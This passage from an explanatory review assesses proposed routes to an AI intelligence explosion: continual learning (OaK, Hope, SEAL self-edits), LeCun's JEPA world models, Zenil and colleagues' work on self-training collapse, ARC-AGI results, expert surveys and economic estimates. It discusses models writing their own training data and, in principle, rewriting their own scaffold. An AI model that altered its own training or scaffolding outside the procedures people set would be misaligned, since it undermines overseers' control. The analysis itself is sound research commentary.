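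Sutton told his MIT audience that the lack of reliable continual learning was the main reason he couldn't show them large-scale examples of OaK. Researchers also need a better way to create useful new features from old ones. OaK depends on continual learning but does not provide a way to achieve it, so, like Good's machine, it is a plan that lacks its hardest part. Sutton still hopes the core of such an agent will fit into about five pages of code.

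He and a colleague, Khurram Javed, have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to work on the problem. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that its algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, the usual protection against forgetting. The company's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. BetaKit describes the venture as in its earliest stages.

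### Nested Learning and Hope

Behrouz and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, also want different parts of a system to learn at different speeds, but they start from language models. In their view, a transformer has only two speeds. Attention adapts to every new token, while the weights that hold long-term knowledge never change after training. Because no part learns at a speed in between, the model can't move what it learns from short-term to long-term memory.

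"Nested Learning" proposes a "continuum memory system", a set of blocks that update at different rates. For example, one block might update every ten tokens, a second every 1,000 and a third every 100,000. The first adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it has learned, while the third changes slowly and retains information longer. If the fast block loses something that a slower one still holds, the network can partly recover it.

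The Hope model combines this memory with a component that learns its own update rule. Engineers choose the formula that changes an ordinary network's weights, but this component learns during training how to change itself in response to what it reads. This is a step towards Yampolskiy's idea of a system that improves its own ability to improve. However, the outermost level of learning is still ordinary pretraining, which Hope can't redesign.

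Behrouz and colleagues tested Hope on learning a new language, learning categories introduced one group after another, answering questions about unfamiliar documents, and finding facts buried in long texts. They call the results promising and the models proofs of concept. The tests measure how well a model takes in and keeps information, which a research agent would need to do, but not whether learning gets easier as the model gains experience. Adding blocks that update more slowly also can't eliminate forgetting, because a fixed number of weights can't hold everything from an endless stream of data.

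### SEAL

SEAL, developed at MIT, lets a language model write its own training data without changing the network's design. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) compare this to a student rewriting lecture notes before an exam. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", usually a list of facts that follow from the passage. It is then trained on the self-edit and tested on questions about the passage, which it can no longer see. If its score improves, reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write similar self-edits.

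The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, and passages from a standard reading test. The scores are the share of questions it answered correctly from memory:

| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and its own notes, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
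| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and its own notes, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training the model on the passage alone barely helped, but training it on its own notes about the passage did. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, its notes were slightly more useful to it than notes written by OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1. Few systems have been shown to get better at teaching themselves in this way. But further rounds brought diminishing returns, and the new notes' advantage over those it wrote before reinforcement learning fell from 7.3 points to 2.8 when the model had to learn 200 passages together.

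The test also supports the case for long context. Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that the model could already understand when they were in its context, so keeping a single passage there would have been simpler.

In a second experiment, a model with one billion weights chose how to train itself on visual puzzles from ARC. The test used eight puzzles, picked because the model could solve them with the right training settings. After reinforcement learning, 29 of the model's 40 self-edits (72.5%) led to the right answer, compared with 20% before. With settings that people had designed, the model solved all eight puzzles.

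Zweiger and colleagues report that as the model learned new passages, its scores on earlier ones gradually fell, although they did not collapse. SEAL had no mechanism to prevent this. Testing each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds because the software had to train and test a new version of the model. The method also needs questions about every passage, which most text doesn't come with. The model could write its own questions, but it might then learn to write easy ones.

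*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) suggests that a future version of its system could write new pretraining data once companies have used up the supply of human text. That would carry a risk of model collapse, in which models get worse by training on the output of other models. A follow-up study, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rewrites the scaffold. In both projects, self-edits could contain only new data and training settings, and a fixed procedure designed by people applied them.

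### What the new companies add

Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. He wants it to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. In September, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company had recruited Junhyuk Oh, who in 2025 was one of the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement-learning algorithms. His work is relevant to an intelligence explosion because a better learning algorithm could speed up all later learning.

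Ineffable's research doesn't yet support any conclusion about its approach. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* found no paper, demonstration or benchmark result, even after the company's training cluster came online in June. FutureSearch's median forecast for a first public result is February 2028, most likely in games or simulated environments.

Tworek's company starts from doubts about reinforcement learning. At OpenAI he had believed that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last thing needed for human-level AI, which in 2024 he thought might arrive the next year. He then saw models' test scores rise faster than their reliability in ordinary use. He came to see training tasks and benchmarks as closely linked, because researchers design both around abilities they already have in mind.

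Tworek now regards reinforcement learning as only one way to learn from experience. People learn to kick a ball by trying, seeing where it goes and adjusting. They often learn mathematics by reading definitions and thinking about how ideas fit together, without outside rewards or thousands of attempts. He wants an architecture that includes its own method of learning and can choose what to keep. His co-founder Rohan Anil, who helped lead the pretraining of Google's Gemini models, adds that it must run efficiently on real chips.

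These requirements are sensible, but they don't determine a design. Tworek's change of mind deserves serious attention because he helped build the systems he criticises. But it doesn't show that present methods will fail at AI research, where many tasks do have clear scores. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* notes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

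### From months to hours

Continual learning could speed up an intelligence explosion mainly by shortening the time between generations. What a system learned could improve it the same day, instead of months later in the next training run. If each daily update made an AI 1% better at research, it would be about 38 times as good after a year. A company that trained a new model every four months would produce only three generations in that year, and each would have to be about 3.4 times as good as the last to keep up.

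That calculation assumes the daily gains never shrink. If each one is 1% smaller than the one before, the AI will be only 2.6 times as good after a year as when it started, and it will never be more than about 2.7 times as good. Rounds that always take a day also can't produce a singularity in the strict sense, according to Ord's generation-time result.

SEAL suggests that rounds lasting hours are realistic for a small model. One round of its reinforcement learning tested five self-edits for each of 50 passages, which would take two to three hours if tested one after another. But those rounds taught the model to take better notes on short passages, whereas an AI researcher has to learn from experiments, some of which take weeks. Silver and Sutton similarly point out that nobody can complete a drug trial overnight, and suggest that such delays may act as a "natural brake" on self-improvement.

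Another obstacle is the amount of experience that learning requires. *Transformer* compares a teenager, who can learn to drive in about 50 hours of practice, with Waymo's self-driving system, which has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. A company could give an agent that much practice with small experiments, but it can't afford thousands of full-size training runs just to teach an agent to plan them. An agent that learned from its work would have to learn a great deal from a few expensive runs.

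No published system that learns while in use is known to have become steadily faster at learning. SEAL came close to testing this, but its gains shrank after two rounds. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* presents another MIT study as a sign that AI will soon improve itself by working directly on networks' weights. However, it claims only that the study "suggests it's possible", which is weaker than evidence that each change makes the next one easier.

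Researchers could test whether a system is getting better at learning by giving it a long series of unfamiliar subjects of equal difficulty and recording how much experience it needs to master each one. The system is improving if that amount keeps falling and it retains what it learned earlier. The series would have to include problems in AI research, because a system could become very quick at learning languages without getting better at building AI.

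## World models and symbolic model synthesis: two arguments that language models lack a necessary part

Sutton's OaK agent would learn what each of its actions does and use that knowledge to plan. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, also puts such a world model at the centre of his design. He thinks that language models can't reach human-level intelligence, partly because they learn about the world from text instead of by observing it. Hector Zenil of King's College London and two colleagues argue that a system can't keep improving itself unless it builds explicit models, such as programs or equations, and tests them against something outside itself. Either argument, if correct, would count against the simplest route to an intelligence explosion, which is to keep training larger language models.

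### LeCun's six modules

LeCun's design, set out in the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), starts from how efficiently people and animals learn. Dawid and LeCun (2023) explain in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* that babies learn between their second and sixth months that hidden objects still exist, and start to understand gravity at around ten months, almost entirely by watching. Reinforcement learning needs an enormous number of trials, which is acceptable in a game but not when driving a car. People avoid most of those trials by imagining what their actions would do.

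The design has six modules:

- **Perception** estimates the current state of the world.
- The **world model** predicts how that state will change if the agent takes a given series of actions.
- The **actor** proposes series of actions and looks for the best one.
- The **cost module** rates each state with a single number, where lower is better. One part of it, the intrinsic cost, is fixed and plays the role of pain or hunger. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost.
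- **Short-term memory** keeps a record of states and their costs.
- The **configurator** adjusts the other modules for the task at hand.

Suppose a car with this design detects a ball rolling into the road. The actor proposes driving on, swerving or braking. The world model predicts that driving on could hit a child following the ball, that swerving would hit an oncoming van and that braking would stop the car in time. The cost module rates these outcomes at, say, 60, 90 and 2, and the car starts to brake because braking has the lowest score. It then takes new sensor readings and repeats the process. Engineers already control machines this way, using a method called model-predictive control, but LeCun's agent would learn its world model from data.

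All the modules are differentiable, so software can calculate how a small change in an action would change the predicted cost. If braking slightly harder would lower the cost, the actor can revise the plan before the car carries it out. LeCun says in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* that the same calculation can train the other modules.

LeCun's argument is about how to reach human-level intelligence and does not address an intelligence explosion. None of the six modules in his design redesigns the agent or trains a successor, and the intrinsic cost never changes. The agent could contribute to an intelligence explosion only by becoming good enough to do AI research, as Good's machine would.

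### Predicting in an abstract space

A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because there are only about 100,000 of them. Longer predictions are much harder because there are about 10^500 possible sequences of 100 tokens, and a video has far too many possible continuations to list. A model that has to give a single prediction for a video tends to give a blurry average of all the possibilities. If a pedestrian might step left or right, the average shows a faint figure on each side.

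Dawid and LeCun point out that a decision rarely depends on every detail. A driver needs to know where a pedestrian will be but can ignore how the leaves behind the pedestrian will move. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) therefore predicts an abstract description of what comes next instead of the pixels or words.

A JEPA takes two related pieces of data, x and y, such as the first and second halves of a video clip. One encoder turns x into a vector, s_x, and another turns y into a vector, s_y. A predictor then estimates s_y from s_x, sometimes with a description of an action as well. Training reduces the distance between the predicted vector and s_y. Because the network doesn't have to reconstruct y, the encoders can leave out details such as the individual leaves on a tree.

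This freedom also allows a useless solution. If both encoders produced the same vector for every input, every prediction would be perfect and the network would have learned nothing. Training therefore has to include a rule that keeps the vectors varied.

JEPA mainly changes the learning rule, specifically what the network has to predict. The encoders and the predictor can be transformers, as they are in the best-known example.

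### V-JEPA 2

That example is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025. It learned by predicting hidden parts of videos. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), it trained on more than a million hours of internet video and scored 77.3% on a test of recognising movements. When it had to predict a person's next action in kitchen videos, its five best guesses included the right one 39.7% of the time.

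Meta's researchers then trained a version that takes actions into account, using only 62 hours of unlabeled robot video. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that this version could use robot arms to pick up and move objects in unfamiliar places, with no training on those tasks and no rewards.

To plan a movement, the software encodes a picture of the goal as a vector. It then predicts where various series of actions would lead and picks the series that ends closest to the goal. For example, suppose the vectors have only two numbers and the goal is (4, 2). If three series would end at (1, 2), (3, 2) and (4, 5), their distances from the goal are 3, 1 and 3, so the software picks the second. The robot takes the first action in that series, looks again and makes a new plan.

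V-JEPA 2 used only 62 hours of robot data, which supports LeCun's claim that watching the world first reduces the data needed for later learning. But it was also trained on a million hours of video. If a ten-month-old baby has been awake for ten hours a day, that is more than 300 times as much as the baby has seen, so V-JEPA 2 hasn't matched the baby's efficiency, which inspired the design.

The robot also needed people to supply subgoals. To move a cup, it might need pictures of the hand on the cup, the cup in the air and the cup in its new place. Dawid and LeCun list breaking a complex task into steps as one of the three main challenges for AI. To solve this, LeCun proposes stacking several JEPAs, with the higher ones predicting further ahead in less detail. V-JEPA 2's robot tests did not show a machine breaking a task into steps for itself.

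### AMI Labs and its rivals

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that the company raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it was starting with fundamental research and could not release a product in three months the way an ordinary AI start-up might.

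At that point, it had neither a product nor a research result of its own, as LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted. But in December 2025 LeCun and some of the engineers who joined him had published VL-JEPA, which applies the design to images and language together. With 1.6 billion weights, it reportedly matched the best two-billion-weight models at understanding images while using 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. This saving is useful, but LeMagIT did not consider the accuracy remarkable.

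The newest results are in two preprints that LeCun's research group released in late May 2026. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes the first, in which David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero study when a JEPA's vectors capture the real causes of its input, such as an object's position and speed, instead of some convenient statistical pattern.

A theorem about LeJEPA, a version of this design, shows that under certain conditions it recovers the true variables up to a rotation. LeJEPA pushes the encoders' vectors towards a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which prevents the encoders from giving every input the same vector. If the true variables are position p and speed v, for example, the network might learn 0.8p + 0.6v and 0.8v − 0.6p instead. No information is lost, because simple arithmetic recovers p and v. Planning with the learned variables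 then leads to the same actions as planning with the true ones.

The conditions are strict, requiring that the true variables follow a Gaussian distribution and that the data cover the possible states roughly evenly. Klindt and colleagues tested the second condition on a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they sampled the arm's positions evenly, the learned vectors accounted for about 95% of the variation in the joint angles. When the data came from an arm pursuing a goal, the vectors never accounted for more than 50%.

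That result is a problem for any agent that learns while pursuing goals. Such an agent spends most of its time in a few kinds of situation, so its own experience may be the wrong data for building an accurate world model. It might have to spend time exploring deliberately instead of working toward its goals. The second preprint, which presents a benchmark, found that current world models are brittle.

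AMI Labs has said little else. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, who leads its work on world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

Other world models do generate images. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a transformer that produces up to a minute of video, and the company says the model improves with more training compute. PAN 2, which a university in Abu Dhabi released in November 2026, predicts changes in an internal representation, as a JEPA does, but then turns the prediction into video. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) explains that this lets people check the prediction against what really happens. A JEPA's prediction is harder to check because it is a vector. These projects show that a developer can build a world model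 without giving up transformers or generative methods.

### Whether AI research needs a world model

LeCun again called language models a dead end at a conference in July 2026, as Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), but some of his earlier reasons now look weaker. In 2023 Dawid and LeCun wrote that most machine-learning systems take a constant number of steps between input and output, and that they "cannot reason or plan". Reasoning models have since overcome the fixed number of steps by using a chain of thought, and OpenAI says it has built an automated research intern.

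This progress doesn't refute LeCun's claim about human-level intelligence, because a human-level machine would also have to cope with the physical world. But AI research happens mostly in text and code, so a system that can't load a dishwasher might still find a better way to train networks. Language models could therefore discover the design that replaces them even if LeCun is right about human-level intelligence.

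A world model could matter more if it modelled experiments rather than physical settings such as kitchens. According to Transformer, such models could in theory simulate cause and effect outside the physical domain, though planning with them has so far worked only on fairly short, specific tasks. If a model could predict which of 100 network designs would perform best after full training, a company would need one large training run instead of many. This would ease the chip shortage that sceptics expect to slow research.

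Researchers already do a simple version of this when they use small training runs to predict the results of a larger one. Predicting the results of unfamiliar designs would be much harder. V-JEPA 2 learned from a million hours of video, but nobody has a comparable record of full-size training runs.

### Why copying oneself is not improvement

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim claim in the full title of *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that self-improvement and a singularity "are not near without symbolic model synthesis". The paper first appeared in January 2026 and has since been revised.

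They start from the idea that a language model could write the training data for its successor, which would write the data for the next one, and so on. They argue that this loop lacks an "improvement operator", a reliable way to turn a system into a better one.

Let Q be the probabilities that the old model gives to its outputs, and R those of its successor. The successor's average error when it learns from the old model's output is

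average error = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) measures how unpredictable the old model's output is, and the successor can't change it. D(Q‖R) measures how much the successor differs from the old model. It is never negative and is zero only if the two are identical, so the best possible successor by this measure is an exact copy.

For example, suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia says "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30% of the time. A successor trained on those answers has an average error of 0.88 bits per answer if it gives them in the same proportions, and 1.10 bits if it says "Canberra" 90% of the time. Training would therefore push the more accurate successor back towards the old model's mistakes.

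In practice, a successor learns from a limited sample, so it can be worse than the model before it. If a word makes up 1% of a model's output, a sample of 100 words has about a 37% chance of missing it. If the successor learns only from that sample, it never uses the word, and neither does any later model in the chain. This is one way model collapse begins. Zenil and colleagues show that, in the simplest case, each round removes an average of 1/N of the remaining diversity, where N is the sample size.

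Real training samples are much larger than 100 words, so the loss per round would be smaller. The studies that Zenil and colleagues review found that collapse can happen when each model's output replaces the previous training data. Developers can prevent it by keeping the old data and adding to it, and some methods of correcting the new data also help.

A training loop can also improve a model without outside data. For example, a model could answer a yes-or-no question 11 times and train its successor on the majority answer. If each attempt has an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 75% of the time. But if each attempt has only a 40% chance, the majority is right only about 25% of the time. Voting reinforces the answer the model already tends to give, and the votes alone don't identify which questions it is getting wrong.

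### How much outside data is enough

Mixing in outside data corrects a self-training loop, and Zenil and colleagues calculate how much it needs. In their model, a fraction α of each round's update comes from a fixed outside source, and the rest comes from the current model. Each round therefore leaves a fraction 1 − α of the difference between the model and the source. After t rounds, the share of the initial error that remains is

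(1 − α₁) × (1 − α₂) × … × (1 − α_t)

The result depends on how quickly α shrinks:

| Outside share in each round | Error left after 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 | 59% | 12% | 0.003% | 0% |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 17% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 58% | 52% | 50.5% | 50% |

In the second case, multiplying 1/2 by 2/3 by 3/4 and so on cancels almost everything and leaves 1/(t + 1), which falls to zero. In the third case, the outside share shrinks so fast that half the error never disappears. The error disappears if the outside shares add up to infinity, even if each share becomes tiny. Ord's result about generation times also depends on whether a sum is finite or infinite.

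This means that a self-training system does not always need a minimum share of its data to come from people, contrary to a common belief. But the formula measures only how closely the model matches its source. If the source is human writing, zero error means perfect imitation of that writing, which is no evidence that the model can surpass the people who wrote it. For the model to surpass them, the training loop needs a way to identify and select outputs that are better than average.

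### What an outside check adds

Zenil and colleagues tested this with 48 short hidden programs that each generate a sequence of zeros and ones. A learner saw the first eight digits, then had 14 rounds to work out the rest. In the first version, the learner predicted a digit and accepted its own prediction as evidence. In the second, it learned the true digit at a random position. In the third, it chose the position where its leading theories' predictions differed most and learned the true digit there.

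| Source of new evidence | Accuracy on later digits | Hidden program found | Average rounds to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner's own predictions | 53.8% | 2.1% | 14.7 |
| True digits at random positions | 99.0% | 87.5% | 7.3 |
| True digits the learner chose | 100% | 100% | 5.0 |

The averages count a failure as 15 rounds. All three learners were perfectly consistent with the evidence they had accepted, so checking for consistency could not have revealed that a learner was wrong.

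The gap between the first row and the others isn't surprising, because the second and third learners received 14 more correct digits. Those two learners received the same amount of information, but choosing the most informative test reduced the time needed by nearly a third. A self-improving research system would need to choose its experiments in the same way, and a better system might choose better experiments. Zenil and colleagues hypothesize that this could provide the feedback an intelligence explosion requires.

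### The test of 26 language models

Zenil and colleagues' other main experiment addresses a claim that language models approximate Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that favours short programs. They listed 177,591 simple programs that generate sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2, such as one that repeats "01" for ever. The list is small enough for a computer to calculate the ideal predictions exactly.

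They then compared 26 language models with a much simpler method, the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code, which predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. After 0, 1, 0, 0, it gives the next 0 a probability of 64%. A predictor that combines many methods and gives KT 10% of the weight will always give a sequence at least a tenth of the probability that KT gives it. It can therefore never fall more than log₂(10), or 3.32, bits behind KT.

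None of the 26 language models stayed within that limit on its worst sequence of 24 digits. The best model fell 4.5 bits behind the simple method, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. A gap of 36.5 bits means the model gave the sequence a probability about 100 billion times lower than the simple method did. On sequences of up to 256 digits, the three models nearest the limit levelled off at about 7 to 13 bits behind, while three others kept falling further behind.

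Larger models did not clearly do better in the experiment. In one family, their predictions were closer to the ideal than those of smaller models, but most of that advantage disappeared when Zenil and colleagues put a space after each digit. In another family, the larger models' predictions were further from the ideal. Extra training to follow instructions or to reason also made little difference.

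These results are narrow. The models had between 0.8 and 35 billion weights and had to predict the next digit without writing out reasoning or running code. The comparison also discarded the probability that a model gave to anything other than the three digits, which for one model was up to 83%. The 3.32-bit limit depends on the choice to give KT 10% of the weight. Zenil and colleagues say the test doesn't cover systems in which a language model is only one component, and AI companies' research agents are such systems. The test is good evidence that these models don't approximate Solomonoff induction closely, but it is not much help in judging whether an agent could improve AI.

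### What counts as symbolic model synthesis

Zenil and colleagues use the term "symbolic model synthesis" to mean building explicit models that can be run or checked, working out what they imply, and testing those implications. Given 2, 4, 6, 8, for example, a system might propose the rule "count up in twos", which predicts that 10 comes next. Other rules fit the same four numbers, so this one could be wrong, and it would be ruled out if the next number were not 10.

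One method they favour runs huge numbers of small programs to see which produce the data. More computing power lets the system consider longer programs, which might give it explanations it could not have found before. But every extra ten bits of length multiplies the number of possible programs by about 1,000.

In another experiment, the learner saw 16 digits from a hidden program and had to predict the next 64. Four methods that searched a list of programs averaged between 64% and 75% accuracy, while a small transformer averaged 54%. The comparison favoured the search methods, because the right program was always on the list and the transformer had only those 16 digits to train on. The method that treated every program matching the digits as equally likely beat the ones that preferred simple programs, which weakens the case for Solomonoff's preference for short programs.

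Zenil and colleagues say that a neural network can meet their definition without a separate symbolic component if it builds executable models, tests them and learns from failed predictions. This narrows their claim a great deal. A coding agent that writes a program, runs it and fixes the errors already does much of what they require. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which proposes algorithms and measures how well they work, probably qualifies.

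They also describe Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra as "neurosymbolic", meaning that the models combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and as "no longer purely statistical LLMs". Neither company has published enough about its model's design for outsiders to confirm this. If the description is right, the leading companies are already adding the missing part, and the paper's title gives little reason to think that a singularity is far away.

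The remaining claim is that a self-improving system can't keep improving by imitating itself and needs a test it doesn't control. This is convincing, but few people who build these systems would disagree. The Darwin Gödel Machine and autoresearch both use such tests. The harder problem is finding tests that also cover open-ended research.

Zenil and colleagues say that a system would count against their argument if it kept making real discoveries in changing fields without building models or using independent tests. Such a system would be hard to recognise because their definition is so broad. They also suggest a more practical experiment, which would give self-training and model synthesis the same computing budget, include some unreliable checkers, and measure whether each method's tested predictions improve from round to round.

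### Chollet's puzzles

The researcher François Chollet made a related argument that was easier to test. In 2019 he introduced ARC-AGI-1, the coloured-grid puzzles that BDH-CQ later attempted. He designed them so that a system that couldn't reason flexibly would fail, however many solutions to old problems it had memorised.

Chollet argued that solving such puzzles requires program search. The solver would try combinations of basic operations, such as rotating a shape or filling an area, until it found a program that worked on all the examples. With 50 operations and a rule that takes five steps, there are 50^5, or 312.5 million, possible programs. A neural network could make the search practical by suggesting promising operations at each step. If it suggested four each time, 1,024 programs would remain.

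Early results on ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles of the same kind, seemed to support him. In May 2025 the best score was 3.0%. By September 2026 it was 95.0%, according to OpenAI's own table of results for GPT-6 Astra.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the fixed puzzles with small interactive games that come with no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. In September the foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold, which is the fairer comparison with other companies' models, and 99.9% with a scaffold that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

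These scores are strong evidence against the view that systems built around language models can't solve unfamiliar abstract problems. They also make it hard to argue that progress on such problems required a separate, hand-built program searcher. They don't rule out that some kind of search is necessary, because a model might search for a rule within its own chain of thought. Chollet suggested something like this when OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. Outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's success comes from search, from a new kind of network or from training on similar puzzles.

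The 37-point gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 scores shows how much can depend on the scaffold. The model did not need a new network to make up for whatever it lacked with the standard scaffold. But OpenAI's features were designed before the test, so the higher score is not evidence that Astra could have improved its own scaffold.

The scores also don't show how efficiently the systems learn. Chollet defined intelligence by how quickly a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much it has practiced. A person can work out one of these games after very little practice with anything similar, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much relevant training Astra had. The games also have definite goals, even if the player has to discover them, while open-ended research may not have any.

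## How researchers judge claims about the architecture of a singularity

Nobody has run any of these designs at full scale for long enough to see whether its improvements speed up, so researchers have to judge the claims from indirect evidence. They ask experts, estimate the strength of the feedback with economic models, study how earlier inventions turned out, and classify existing systems by how much of their own improvement they carry out.

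### What experts expect

In August and September 2025, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities about automated AI research. All but two thought it could lead to an intelligence explosion. The academics tended to be more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers, who see unpublished results but also have a financial interest in them.

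This agreement is weaker than it looks, because a researcher who puts the chance of an explosion at 2% and one who puts it at 80% both think it could happen. The interviews also concerned what would follow once AI did the research, so they do not establish what kind of AI that would be.

Few surveys cover architecture. The closest is one that AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, ran for its 2025 panel on the future of the field. Of its 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. This is consistent with the interviews, because someone can doubt that larger language models will reach general intelligence and still expect them to help find a design that does.

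Language models have improved a great deal since that survey, but this hasn't settled the question. Companies relied on reinforcement learning and better scaffolds as well as larger models, and OpenAI's Astra loops some of its layers. Someone in the 76% could count these as the new methods the field needed, while someone in the minority could call them refinements of the current approach. There is also no agreement that general intelligence has arrived.

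The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, looked into why experts disagree. In July 2025 it held a closed workshop for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. They often talked past each other because they had different models of how automation would proceed:

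- **Explosion.** AI takes over more and more of the research. The boost to productivity starts at perhaps 20%, then grows to 10-fold, 100-fold and 1,000-fold, and any bottleneck soon gives way.
- **Fizzle.** AI takes over the research in the same way, but the results are too small to drive further improvement, and progress levels off.
- **Amdahl's law.** AI speeds up some tasks, such as programming, but the tasks it can't do set the overall pace. The name comes from a rule about the speed of computers.
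- **Expanding pie.** Each time AI masters a task, people find that progress now requires some other contribution that AI can't yet make. Research may go very fast, but people stay at the centre of it.

These models describe research rather than machines, but they include assumptions about architecture. The last two assume that the AI lacks some ability, such as devising a new research programme, and that working faster won't supply it. The first assumes either that the AI has no such gap or that faster research will close it.

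Toner and colleagues found no consensus on which model is right, but participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that people should prepare for one now. In September 2026, the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio put their names to a joint paper with OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, so some people in both academia and AI companies take the subject seriously. But people who put their names to such a paper already think the subject is important, so they are not a representative sample of the field.

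Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers lack clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. If he is right, counting expert opinions mostly measures which picture of recursive self-improvement is popular. Those opinions are also far from independent, because most of the experts have seen the same benchmark results and read the same forecasts.

### Economic estimates of the feedback

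Economists have tried to measure the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) conclude that it is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself but is getting stronger. Roughly speaking, progress would still slow if people stopped adding chips and researchers.

This is compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, because progress can be faster without continuing to accelerate. But the strength of today's feedback is a poor guide to how strong it would be with a different architecture. Current models rely on people to choose the research questions. The feedback might become much stronger if a new design could choose good questions by itself, or weaker if the design needed ever larger experiments.

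The most important dispute in this work is over whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Economists describe this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries. The higher σ is, the more easily one replaces the other. A standard formula for research output is

output = (½ · C^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

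Here C is the computing power for experiments and L is research labour, both measured relative to today. The formula gives them equal weight, which is an assumption made for simplicity. Suppose that C stays fixed while AI multiplies L:

| σ | Speed-up from 1,000 times the labour | Speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 6.0 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
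| 2.6 | About 330 | No limit |

If σ is 0.5, even an infinite number of AI researchers would only double the pace of research. An explosion driven by software alone would be impossible unless the AI researchers also found ways to get more out of each experiment.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated σ from figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they counted each company's computing power directly, σ was about 2.6, which implies that labour can easily replace chips. They then adjusted for the growing size of the leading models by counting how many experiments near that size each company could run. This gave a σ of about zero, which implies that extra researchers add almost nothing without more chips.

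The same few companies therefore provide evidence for both sides. The first calculation is the better guide if researchers can learn from small experiments what works in large networks. The second is better if they have to test their ideas near full size, because the leading models have grown so much that even a much larger supply of chips may allow few such tests.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) think some acceleration is plausible, though they accept that a shortage of computing power or the difficulty of fitting AI into an organisation's work could dampen it. To reduce the uncertainty, they want companies to track how researchers divide their time and how much research spending goes on capital, such as chips, instead of people. These figures could show which input is scarce, but not whether a different architecture would need less of it.

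### Gains that appear only at large scale

Past inventions provide some evidence on whether small experiments are enough. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made AI training so much more efficient between 2012 and 2023 that a developer still using the methods of 2012 would have needed 22,000 times as much computing power to get the same result. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

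Gundlach and colleagues began by removing important inventions from small networks and measuring how much efficiency was lost. These inventions accounted for less than a tenfold gain. From published results, the researchers estimated that other inventions had contributed less than another tenfold. Together, the inventions explained less than a 100-fold gain, leaving most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

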